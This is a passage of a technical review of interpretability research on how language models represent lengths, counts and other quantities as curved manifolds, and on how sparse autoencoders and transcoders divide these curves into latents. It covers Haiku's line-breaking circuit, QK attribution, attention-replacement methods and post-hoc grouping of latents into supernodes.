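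Let $a(r)$ be the vector for $r$ characters remaining and $b(n)$ the vector for a next token of $n$ characters. A linear readout $w$ of their sum gives

$$w^{\top}\bigl(a(r)+b(n)\bigr) = f(r)+g(n).$$

If $f$ falls as the remaining space increases and $g$ rises by the same amount as the word gets longer, the readout depends only on $n-r$. A single plane then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Because the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, the readout can weight one variable without affecting the other.

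The parallelogram constraint explains why this step needs no lookup table, unlike addition. Suppose a latent fires on two cases in which the word is too long, $n_1 > r_1$ and $n_2 > r_2$. If the words are swapped, at least one must still be too long, because otherwise $n_2 \le r_1 < n_1 \le r_2 < n_2$, which is impossible. A latent can therefore detect an overlong word from a simple sum of inputs. This doesn't work for a latent that detects from the final digits whether a total ends in 5. Haiku also has latents that suppress the newline when the next token just fits.

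On real text, the plane predicted whether a newline should come next with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a random position where a newline belongs scores higher than a random position where one doesn't. The errors come both from the plane, which uses only three dimensions, and from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word. The plane therefore approximates the decision well but doesn't fully describe how Haiku makes it.

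Haiku also doesn't seem to apply the rule to every possible next word. A more thorough mechanism would take the probability of every word that is too long and move it to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. They found that the two distributions were quite different and take this as evidence against such a mechanism.

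### Disrupting the count with "@@"

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the counting heads to find text that would confuse Haiku. They looked at what these heads do in other text and found that, in code diffs, some attend from a newline to "@@" instead of the previous newline. Diffs use "@@" as a delimiter, so it makes sense to restart the character count there.

They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The relevant heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break. To check whether any odd insertion would do this, they tried 180 two-character strings at the same positions. The probability of a newline was 0.79 in the original prompt. Most strings reduced it moderately, but the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few strings had a much larger effect, and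 most of these were related to code or other delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}". The strings that disrupted the prediction most also tended to draw the counting heads' attention away from the previous newline.

The effect also appears in prompts that ask which of two texts is shorter. If one option contains "@@", Haiku tends to judge that option's length by only the part after the delimiter. When that part is longer than the other option, Haiku correctly picks the other option. The order of the options did not affect the result. This is more informative than the lost newline because it suggests that "@@" restarts the count rather than just confusing the model.

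The test is good evidence that Haiku's line breaking depends on where these heads attend, but it is weaker evidence for the geometry, because describing the same heads as connections between latents would also predict that the wrong starting point leads to the wrong count. The comparison across the 180 strings is also just a correlation on one prompt, and strings associated with code could affect the newline in other ways.

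### The missing comparison in a frozen graph

An ordinary attribution graph omits the step in which a boundary head compares the count with the width. The graph can show that information about the width travels from an earlier newline to latents that detect the end of the line. But attention is frozen, so the graph can't show that the head attended to the newline because the current count was close to that width. Changing the count from 42 to 20 in the local replacement model would not change the head's attention to the newline.

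Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed QK attribution to recover this information. They replace the residual stream at each of the two positions with a sum of latents. If $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activations and decoder directions at the current position, and $b_j$ and $e_j$ are those at the earlier one, the attention score becomes

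$$S = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_j + \text{bias and error terms}, \qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K.$$

Each term corresponds to one pair of latents, and the terms sum exactly to the attention score. For a boundary head, the leading pair is a count latent and a line-width latent. The method therefore recovers the comparison between count and line width, but as a list of pairs. An analyst has to combine many such lists to see that one rotation explains them all.

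A graph also needs to show which heads carry each edge. This is difficult when latents are several layers apart, because information can pass through different chains of heads. In a model with 32 heads per layer, each layer has 33 routes between two positions, counting the residual connection, so a connection across three layers can take nearly 36,000 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But edges through the MLPs, which are linear with transcoders, are then nonlinear and may be specific to the prompt.

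Interventions show that the pairs can identify what a head attends to. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one important latent at "Sally" represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed it only from the attention scores of selected heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. This required changing about 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

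QK attribution explains attention scores, but attention also depends on competition between positions. A boundary head may attend strongly to the newline because the newline's score is high or because other tokens' scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at all positions, but they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects. Some models also rotate queries and keys according to token position, which adds information that isn't in the residual stream.

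### One rotation or a hundred pairs

The earlier comparison between 100 weights and a 36-entry matrix also applies to a boundary head if the line width, like the character count, has ten latents and a six-dimensional subspace. This is only a rough calculation, because Gurnee and colleagues do not give the number of line-width latents.

| Description of one boundary head | Numbers needed on one prompt | Numbers needed for all counts and widths |
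|---|---|---|
| Pairs of latents | 4 to 9 | up to 100 |
| General bilinear map | 36 | 36 |
| Rotation along known curves | 1 | 1 |

If two or three latents are active for each variable, a single prompt involves only four to nine pairs. A bilinear map between the two subspaces has 36 entries, so a list of pairs is the shorter description of the head's attention on one prompt. The map is shorter for explaining the head's behaviour across every count and width, because three boundary heads could involve up to 300 pairs but only 108 matrix entries.

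The single offset in the last row takes the curves as given. It is also an average, because Haiku represents higher counts less precisely and the offset may differ between widths. Even so, three average offsets are far easier to understand than 300 weights. The weights also aren't independent. If the latents' decoders lie in the two six-dimensional subspaces, each table of 100 weights has rank at most 6.

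An analyst can sometimes summarize a head's QK matrix without knowing any curves. Kamath and colleagues studied heads that help Haiku answer whether a banana is yellow. One group attends more strongly when the colour and object match, and another when they don't. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix tend to be positive for the first group and negative for the second. When an eigenvalue is positive, two similar vectors along its direction raise the attention score. The same heads also seem to check simple sums, so the eigenvalue pattern describes something more general than a list of colours and fruits, but it is much less specific than a boundary head's rotation.

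### Replacing the attention layers

Another approach is to replace attention layers with simpler units, much as transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 attention heads in a layer with about 32,000 new ones, of which 128 are active per token. Each new head writes along only one direction, so its output can be described by a single number, like a latent's activation.

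The inputs to the attention scores were harder to simplify. Performance fell when He and colleagues used fewer dimensions for queries and keys, especially fewer than the original heads had, so they kept all 128 and made groups of Lorsa heads share the same QK matrices. They suggest that the comparison between queries and keys may be multidimensional. Boundary heads would fit this explanation, because their outputs are nearly one-dimensional but their comparison relies on a curve in several dimensions. The drop in performance is only indirect evidence for this, because it could also be a training problem.

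Lorsa can still divide one variable among several units. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. These heads are similar to the arithmetic latents in Haiku, and a graph that contains them would need several nodes to represent one number.

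Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They contain both transcoder latents and Lorsa heads. Selecting a Lorsa head shows the pairs of latents that contribute most to its attention score. The attention step therefore appears as a node in the graph, but its explanation is still a list of pairs.

Anthropic had tried a similar replacement layer before turning to QK attribution. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a layer with many heads and a penalty on the rank of their matrices. They found some interpretable heads but could not solve the training problems. They also proposed QK diagonalization, which involves training query and key units in pairs, so that each query unit interacts only with its paired key unit. In one version, the units are vectors and their interaction is a dot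 product. This would be a natural way to represent a boundary head, with the count as one vector and the width as the other.

Researchers can also retrain the model to use fewer attention connections, which leaves less to explain. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to use only about 0.4% of their attention connections while keeping the original pretraining loss. The circuits for specific tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. However, a remaining head could still compare two curved variables. The results also describe the retrained model, which may not work like the original.

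### What the geometric account leaves out

The curves describe Haiku's estimates of several lengths, but Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model handles uncertainty in those estimates. They also don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. It could use the longest line so far or give more weight to recent ones. The difference matters because a line in wrapped text usually ends a few characters before the limit, and some documents change their line width partway through.

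The next word is harder to account for when there are several candidates of different lengths, or when it takes more than one token. The separating plane uses the length of a single token, which is shorter than a multi-token word, so there must be some additional mechanism for those words. Footnotes and links in formatted text are also difficult, because some of their characters may not count towards the visible line.

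The geometric account also doesn't cover the semantic steps. It can explain why "aluminum" doesn't fit on the line, but not how Haiku gets from "atomic number 13" to that word. The full explanation of the newline therefore combines curves with ordinary latent nodes.

### Similar transformations in other circuits

The addition circuits that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe and the counting-down mechanism that Dunefsky and colleagues describe also compute on curves. Both support the idea that models reuse such operations, but both involve numerical quantities, where curves are easiest to find.

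Bassi and Tomar looked for geometric transformations in a wider set of tasks, using Gemma-2 and Qwen3-4B. For each attention head, they measured the distances between the average activations for different values, such as indentation levels, before and after applying the head's query matrix. Their twist score is

$$\text{twist} = 1-\operatorname{corr}(d_{\text{before}},\,d_{\text{after}}),$$

so a head that changes the relative distances more gets a higher score. They also checked whether the values stayed in order along the main direction after the transformation.

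| Task | Highest twist, Gemma-2-2B | Highest twist, Gemma-2-9B | Highest twist, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

For indentation, the high-scoring heads in Qwen largely kept the values in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. For numeric magnitude, the correlations were at most 0.23, so a high score alone doesn't indicate a useful transformation. Bassi and Tomar compare the indentation heads to the boundary heads in Haiku.

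The twist score is weak evidence for that comparison. An exact rotation leaves all distances unchanged and would score 0, so the score could miss a head that does what a boundary head does. It also measures only the query side, whereas a boundary head has to align the count in the query with the width in the key. Bassi and Tomar showed that changing the relevant subspaces made probes less accurate, but they did not test whether it changed the models' output. Their results show that heads distort ordered representations to different degrees, but not that the heads form a circuit made of rotations.

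None of these studies discovered both a manifold and its transformation without starting from a known variable. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose numbers, the counting-down tasks specify a length, and Bassi and Tomar labelled every token before looking for curves. Gurnee and colleagues used latents to help find the curves, but they had chosen a task that requires counting and needed the true values to draw them. Engels and colleagues came closer to unsupervised discovery when they found the circle of weekdays by grouping latents. However, this identified only the representation, and they chose weekday arithmetic to test it after recognizing what the circle contained.

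## Controlled tests of how sparse dictionaries divide a manifold

Haiku's ten count latents show one way a dictionary can divide a curve. But researchers only know that curve from Haiku's activations, so they can't check the latents against a true shape. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues made such a check possible by training SAEs on artificial activations built from manifolds of known shape. They then made similar measurements on Llama 3.1 8B.

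### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues treat each activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds. Each manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ lies in a flat subspace of $k_i$ dimensions, which may be shifted from the origin. A circle has $k_i = 2$ and a helix has $k_i = 3$. If the $k_i$ add up to more than the dimension of the activation space, the subspaces must overlap, which is superposition for manifolds.

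An SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a set $S^*$ of at most $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ latents such that

$$\Bigl\| x_m - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x_m)\,D_i \Bigr\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x_m \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $z_i$ is a latent's activation and $D_i$ its decoder direction. The set $S^*$ is the same for every point, so its latents work like coordinate axes for the whole manifold.

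For example, the days of the week might lie at seven points on a circle. If the SAE captures the circle, a couple of latents act as the horizontal and vertical axes, and their relative strengths give the day. If it shatters the circle, each day has its own latent, and moving from Wednesday to Thursday switches one off and another on. In dilution, Wednesday might activate five latents out of twenty, and Thursday four of those five plus a new one. Bhalla and colleagues count both shattering and dilution as tiling.

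All three arrangements can reconstruct the activations equally well, but they would produce different attribution graphs. Capture gives the same few nodes on every prompt about weekdays. Shattering gives a different node for each day. Dilution gives several nodes per day, and an analyst can't interpret any of these nodes without the others.

This account of capture is slightly too simple because latents can't be negative. Two non-negative latents can only produce points within a wedge of less than 180°, so they can't reconstruct a full circle around the origin. Doing so takes at least three latents, or four if each axis has a separate latent for each direction. A bias could shift the circle to where two latents are enough, but it would also apply to activations unrelated to weekdays.

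### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that low reconstruction error guarantees capture under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace that exactly $k$ of the latents span. The dictionary must also be incoherent, which means that the absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions stays below a limit $\mu$, with

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

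If the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most $\lambda$, the SAE then captures it at a precision proportional to $\lambda$.

The incoherence condition is strict. For a circle, the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions is limited to 1/3, so all directions must be at least 70.5° apart, counting opposite directions as the same. For a six-dimensional subspace, the limit is 1/11, which requires a separation of at least about 85°.

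This condition rules out tiling by assumption. Any three lines through the origin of a plane include two that are at most 60° apart, so a dictionary that meets the condition can't have a third latent in the plane of a circle. Likewise, in higher dimensions, no extra latent can lie in the subspace. Ten latents in six dimensions, as in Haiku, must include a pair with an absolute similarity of at least 0.27, about three times the limit. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries that already have the right axes and no others, and it doesn't show that training produces such a dictionary.

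The proof also assumes an ideal encoder that uses orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure picks the latent that best fits the activation, refits the strengths of all the latents picked so far, and repeats this on whatever remains unexplained. A trained encoder computes one dot product per latent and applies its threshold or selection rule in a single pass, so it can't check whether another latent has already explained the same part of the activation. Bhalla and colleagues call this difference the amortization gap, and the theorem puts no limit on its size.

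Training SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder to close the gap may improve reconstruction without improving the latents. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested such SAEs on synthetic data with known features and found that they exploited noise from superposition to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

### Forty-eight known shapes

For their own synthetic benchmark, Bhalla and colleagues used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, rescaled the resulting 48 manifolds to equal size, and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points, keeping only the $k$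 most active latents for each input and varying $k$ from 3 to 25.

They measured capture with a restricted $R^2$. For each manifold, they selected the $n$ decoder directions that best explained it, kept only the activations of those latents, and compared the resulting reconstruction with the manifold's true contribution to the data. A score near 1 with $n = k_i$ would mean that a compact set of latents captures the manifold. They also counted the latents that fire on each manifold and measured how much of the manifold each latent covers.

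As $k$ increased, the SAEs went through three regimes:

| Active latents per input | How the SAE represents a manifold |
|---|---|
| Few | Unrelated manifolds share latents, and each manifold is shattered across several groups |
| Intermediate | A compact set of latents spans the manifold's subspace |
| Many | Many redundant latents fire for each point, and each becomes less specific |

Capture was best near $k = 4$, which is surprisingly low because each input contains four manifolds that together span about ten dimensions. Four active latents provide only one per manifold on average, too few for capture as Bhalla and colleagues define it. The peak therefore seems to mark the best partial reconstruction from $k_i$ latents, not full capture. When the researchers later grouped latents by when they fire, the groups were cleanest with about 8 to 16 active latents, closer to the number that full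 capture would require.

The benchmark is also easier than a language model in some ways. If a line segment counts as one dimension, the 48 manifolds span 126 dimensions in total, which just fits into 128. The manifolds are also equally common and combined at random, whereas in text some features are far more common than others and related ones tend to occur together.

### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

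Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the real model's residual stream at layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To find manifolds, they wrote prompts that varied one quantity, such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", or used existing datasets. The nine resulting manifolds included temperature, age, colour, the day of the week, the year and sentence length.

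None of the SAE types captured these manifolds compactly. As Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, the explained variance kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions each manifold needs, then levelled off. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime, where the number of latents is often at least ten times the number of dimensions. Requiring latents to be non-negative would explain a factor of about two, so most of the excess must have another cause.

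The individual latents still make some sense. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some latents that fire for years with a particular final digit and others that carry information about the decade. This resembles the separate paths for final digits and approximate size in Haiku's addition circuit. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same work, shows a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and a latent for extreme heat at the other. Each label fits its end of the scale, but neither indicates that the latents belong to one variable.

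Similar evidence comes from another model, Mistral 7B. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, selected 77 SAE latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the selected latents' activation.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs with one another. Decoder directions and activations on random text matched poorly between SAEs, but activations on the points of a single manifold matched well. The SAEs seem to capture the same manifold shape even though they divide it differently. This is a good reason to use the shape rather than individual latents as the unit of analysis, at least for variables whose shape is already known.

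### Grouping latents by when they fire

If a dictionary dilutes a manifold, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, which was enough to find the weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this method is unreliable. Latents that capture a manifold may be nearly orthogonal, like good coordinate axes, and latents that tile it may point in different directions unless they cover neighbouring stretches. For example, two latents on opposite sides of a circle have opposite decoder directions, so similarity links them only through a chain of latents between them.

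Their alternative uses the pattern of which latents fire together:

1. Run the SAE on many activations and record only whether each latent is on ($s_i = +1$) or off ($s_i = -1$).

2. Fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It gives each pattern the probability
$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr).$$
The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ for the direct relation between two latents.

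3. Divide the latents into communities with strong couplings inside each community. This step uses the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, so latents that avoid each other can end up in the same community.

4. Apply PCA to each community's activations and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

Normalizing the probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by predicting each latent from all the others. In the Ising model, the log-odds that latent $i$ is on are

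$$\log\frac{p(s_i=+1 \mid \text{rest})}{p(s_i=-1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2\Bigl(h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\,s_j\Bigr).$$

With a coupling of −0.5, for example, switching on latent $j$ lowers the log-odds of latent $i$ by 2, which divides the odds by about 7.4. A coupling of zero means the two latents are independent given the states of all the others. Two latents may often fire together only because both follow a third. The Ising model can attribute their correlation to that third latent, which ordinary correlation cannot do.

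The signs of the couplings show how the dictionary represents the manifold. They are mostly positive in capture because the latents fire together, mostly negative in shattering because the latents exclude one another, and mixed in dilution. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in a group, which gives values near +1 for capture and near −1 for shattering.

The boundary between shattering and dilution depends on a threshold that the analyst chooses. Suppose ten latents lie along a line, as in Haiku, and only neighbours have positive couplings. Nine of the 45 pairs are positive and 36 are negative, so the average sign is −0.6. This would count as shattering with a threshold of 0.5 but as dilution with a threshold of 0.7.

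On the synthetic data, the groups closely matched the true manifolds and reproduced their shapes. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity, using the three most relevant latents for each of colour, weekday and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while the similarity of decoder directions and the correlation of activation strengths did not. But a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, worked about as well as the Ising model. The comparison used only nine latents, all chosen because their manifolds were already known, so it doesn't show whether the Ising model is worth the added complexity.

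The full procedure is more impressive because it needs no labels. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, it recovered temperature, colour and political bias as separate communities. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues describe this manifold's shape but don't report an intervention to test whether Llama uses it.

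### Where the grouping fails

The procedure works poorly on latents with mixed selectivity, which respond to more than one variable. Suppose a latent fires for numbers that end in 7, whether they are years, ages or temperatures. Its couplings would connect three otherwise separate manifolds. Dividing the latents into communities would either merge the three manifolds or assign the latent to one and leave gaps in the other two. Some of Haiku's count latents also depend on the line width, so the problem isn't limited to Llama.

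Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping after training as "a workaround, not a solution". The method finds clear communities when the couplings have a consistent sign, as in capture or shattering. They acknowledge that dilution doesn't produce such well-defined communities, which is why they need the PCA check at the end. The method is therefore least reliable in the regime where they found all of their trained SAEs.

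The number of couplings may also hinder circuit tracing. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and the larger open CLT for Gemma 2 2B, with 2.5 million latents, has about three trillion. An analyst could restrict the search to latents active on a chosen set of prompts, but would then be less likely to find unexpected variables.

### Whether larger dictionaries keep dividing the same curve

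A larger dictionary could use its extra latents to find rare features or to divide a common manifold more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocating a limited number of latents. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and has loss $L_i(n_i)$ when the dictionary spends $n_i$ latents on it, the best allocation of $N$ latents minimizes

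$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, but each additional latent on a manifold may reduce the loss slightly further. If the manifold is very common, adding another latent to it can therefore reduce the loss more than using that latent for a rare feature.

Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no further gain, which gives $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found, $D$, grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows more slowly:

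$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many features. The effect was more extreme in a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold. A dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to that manifold.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly, with $\beta$ around 0.05. When they also varied the distance of the points from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the improvement stopped at about $2d$ latents for a $d$-dimensional feature, probably because the SAEs learned one latent for each end of each axis. This also happened with JumpReLU and a tanh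 penalty, the combination that Ameisen and colleagues use for CLTs.

Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against runaway tiling, since real features usually vary in strength. In the earlier example of two circles, a stronger input made more latents fire, so a latent with a fixed threshold can detect position precisely only if the strength hardly changes.

Dalili and Mahdavi's theory seems to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular latents for a plane, and an input of length 1 lies halfway between them. Reconstructing it exactly takes an activation of about 0.71 from each latent, for a total of about 1.41. A third latent pointing straight at the input would need an activation of only 1, which reduces a penalty on total activation. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding a suitable direction always lowers the average loss if the penalty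 isn't too large, even though the original latents already span the space.

The two results are compatible, because Dalili and Mahdavi assume the best possible activations for every input, whereas Michaud and colleagues trained encoders. An extra latent may be useful in principle but hard for a simple encoder to activate on the right inputs. The proof also applies only to a penalty on total activation, and current CLTs use a different penalty.

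Dalili and Mahdavi also show how the number of latents grows if only $k$ may be active at once and $k$ is smaller than the feature's dimension $d$. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ for inputs of length $t$, a dictionary needs at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, halving the error doubles this minimum. For a six-dimensional feature with two active latents, it quadruples. The second case doesn't describe Haiku's character count, however, because the theorem requires the feature to fill part of its subspace in every direction. The count occupies only a thin curve in six dimensions, so it can manage with far fewer latents.

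### Evidence from trained dictionaries

If a dictionary used thousands of latents on one small manifold, many of their decoder directions would be nearly identical. Michaud and colleagues looked for such near-duplicates in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Decoder directions were more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were extremely similar. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues suggest that training may have started to tile a manifold there and then shut down the redundant latents.

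They leave open which regime real SAEs are in, partly because $\alpha$ is hard to estimate. They suggest a value between about 0.5 and 0.7, based on how quickly the firing frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank. This estimate looks unreliable, because the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and in their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. A negative value would put the SAEs safely in the regime where larger dictionaries keep finding new features. However, the firing frequencies of latents may be a poor guide to those of features, especially if several latents share one feature.

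Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, provide newer evidence from 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied by layer, and the geometry of the activations predicted this variation better than depth alone. In a separate experiment on 150 synthetic manifolds, intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. This supports the idea that geometry controls how much extra latents help. But Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of each layer's activations as a whole, so their results don't show how many latents go to any one feature. Most layers also had SAEs of only two sizes.

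The allocation model predicts that extra latents will accumulate on the most common manifolds. Haiku's character count is a useful test because it is active on nearly every token, but Gurnee and colleagues found that crosscoders of several sizes divide it in much the same way. Ten latents in a six-dimensional subspace is also close to the limit of $2d = 12$ that Michaud and colleagues observed. This may be a coincidence, because Haiku's latents each cover one stretch of the curve and don't look like the two ends of six axes. Still, both results suggest that a dictionary can stop dividing a manifold once it has a modest number of latents.

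The heavy dilution in Llama is harder to reconcile with this. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers selected latents. Gurnee and colleagues looked for latents with smooth, strong responses to the character count, whereas Bhalla and colleagues kept adding any latent that helped to reconstruct the manifold, including those of mixed selectivity. Applying the second method to Haiku might well identify more than ten latents. A manifold can also occupy many latents in one dictionary without occupying more in a larger one, so dilution isn't evidence of runaway tiling. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of two sizes, but they report an average over manifolds and architectures, which doesn't settle whether a given manifold occupies more latents in the larger SAE.

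### From autoencoders to transcoders

All of these tests used SAEs, while most attribution graphs use transcoders. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately has to preserve the shape of a manifold. A transcoder needs to represent a variable only as precisely as the MLP's output depends on it, so it might divide a manifold more coarsely than an SAE does, or at different places.

Capture is also harder to define in a CLT because each latent has several decoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of each latent's decoder norm goes to later layers in open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. For latents whose encoders don't match a single neuron, the share was generally above 80%. A test of capture that used only each latent's decoder for its own layer would therefore miss most of what these latents write.

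In 2026, an independent researcher looked for the weekday circle in an open CLT for Gemma 2 2B, a first step towards filling this gap. Goodfire had earlier found circles in both the activations and the answer probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?" The new test used similar questions and took the residual stream at the last token in layer 20 of 26. It compared the average position of each answer in the residual stream, the output probabilities and the CLT's latents. In all three, a two-dimensional projection showed the seven days in order around a closed curve.

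A fair comparison with the CLT uses activations from which the mean has been subtracted, because a CLT can use its bias to remove a mean direction that all the activations share. Emmanuel Ameisen pointed this out after a first comparison, made without the subtraction, in which the CLT seemed to give by far the cleanest result. The average vectors for all seven days had cosine similarities close to 1 in the residual stream but were clearly distinct in the CLT.

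A large shared mean can make a circle almost invisible in cosine similarities. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the same vector of length 10, at right angles to the circle's plane, is added to each. Neighbouring days then have a cosine similarity of 0.996, and the most distant days 0.981. Without the shared vector, the same circle gives 0.62 and −0.90.

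After centring, most of the CLT's advantage disappeared. The remaining difference was that in the CLT, all pairs of neighbouring days had a positive similarity and all other pairs a negative one. In the residual stream and the outputs, this pattern was less consistent, and Friday, Saturday and Sunday tended to form a group. Days spaced evenly around a circle would produce the same signs as the CLT. If each day had its own latent and shared none, centring would instead give all pairs the same similarity of about −0.17. The result is therefore some evidence against complete shattering.

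The spacing was no more even in the CLT than in the residual stream. The standard deviation of the seven distances along the curve, as fractions of its length, was about 0.06 in both, compared with 0.03 in the output probabilities.

The clean circle is weaker evidence about the CLT than it appears. The researcher describes calculating the latent values by multiplying the residual stream by the encoder matrix and adding the bias. If no threshold was applied afterward, these values are a linear transformation of the residual stream. Such a transformation normally turns a circle into an ellipse, so the days would be expected to stay in order whatever the CLT had learned. An attribution graph contains only latents that pass the threshold, and the test doesn't show how many pass for each day or how much these sets overlap between days.

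The test also leaves out the decoders and includes no intervention, so it can't distinguish capture from dilution in a CLT or show that the latents pass the weekday to later layers. The result makes it plausible that the CLT's encoder preserves the circle, for one familiar variable at one layer. A closer equivalent of Bhalla and colleagues' test would use the thresholded activations and measure the restricted $R^2$ separately for each layer that the latents write to. The target would have to be the manifold's contribution to each MLP's output, which is harder to isolate than a circle in the residual stream.

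## Tests of grouping latents into one node after training

When a dictionary has split a variable among many latents, an analyst can group those latents into one node in the graph without training anything new. Researchers have done this by hand, with fixed rules, or with language models. They designed most of these methods for concepts such as "Texas", and few of their tests involve a variable that lies on a curve.

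### How analysts form supernodes by hand

Each member of a supernode is a latent at one token position, so the same latent can belong to a supernode at one position and not at another. Ameisen and colleagues have no fixed rule for grouping latents. They group latents that fire in similar contexts, promote similar output tokens or have similar edges, depending on what matters for the claim they want to make. They generally want the members to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Members can also have meanings unrelated to the prompt. In a graph about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one supernode includes a latent that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan".

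They tried clustering latents automatically, by decoder vectors or by the graph's adjacency matrix, but no method produced all the groups they needed. One likely reason is that the right groups depend on the question. Latents for "digital" and "dog" are interchangeable when a model writes an acronym, because only the initial D matters, but not when it describes a pet. Their decoder vectors are the same on both prompts, so clustering by decoders would group them the same way for both.

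Grouping by hand is subjective, and annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes are and left readers to judge.

### Why single latents make prompts hard to compare

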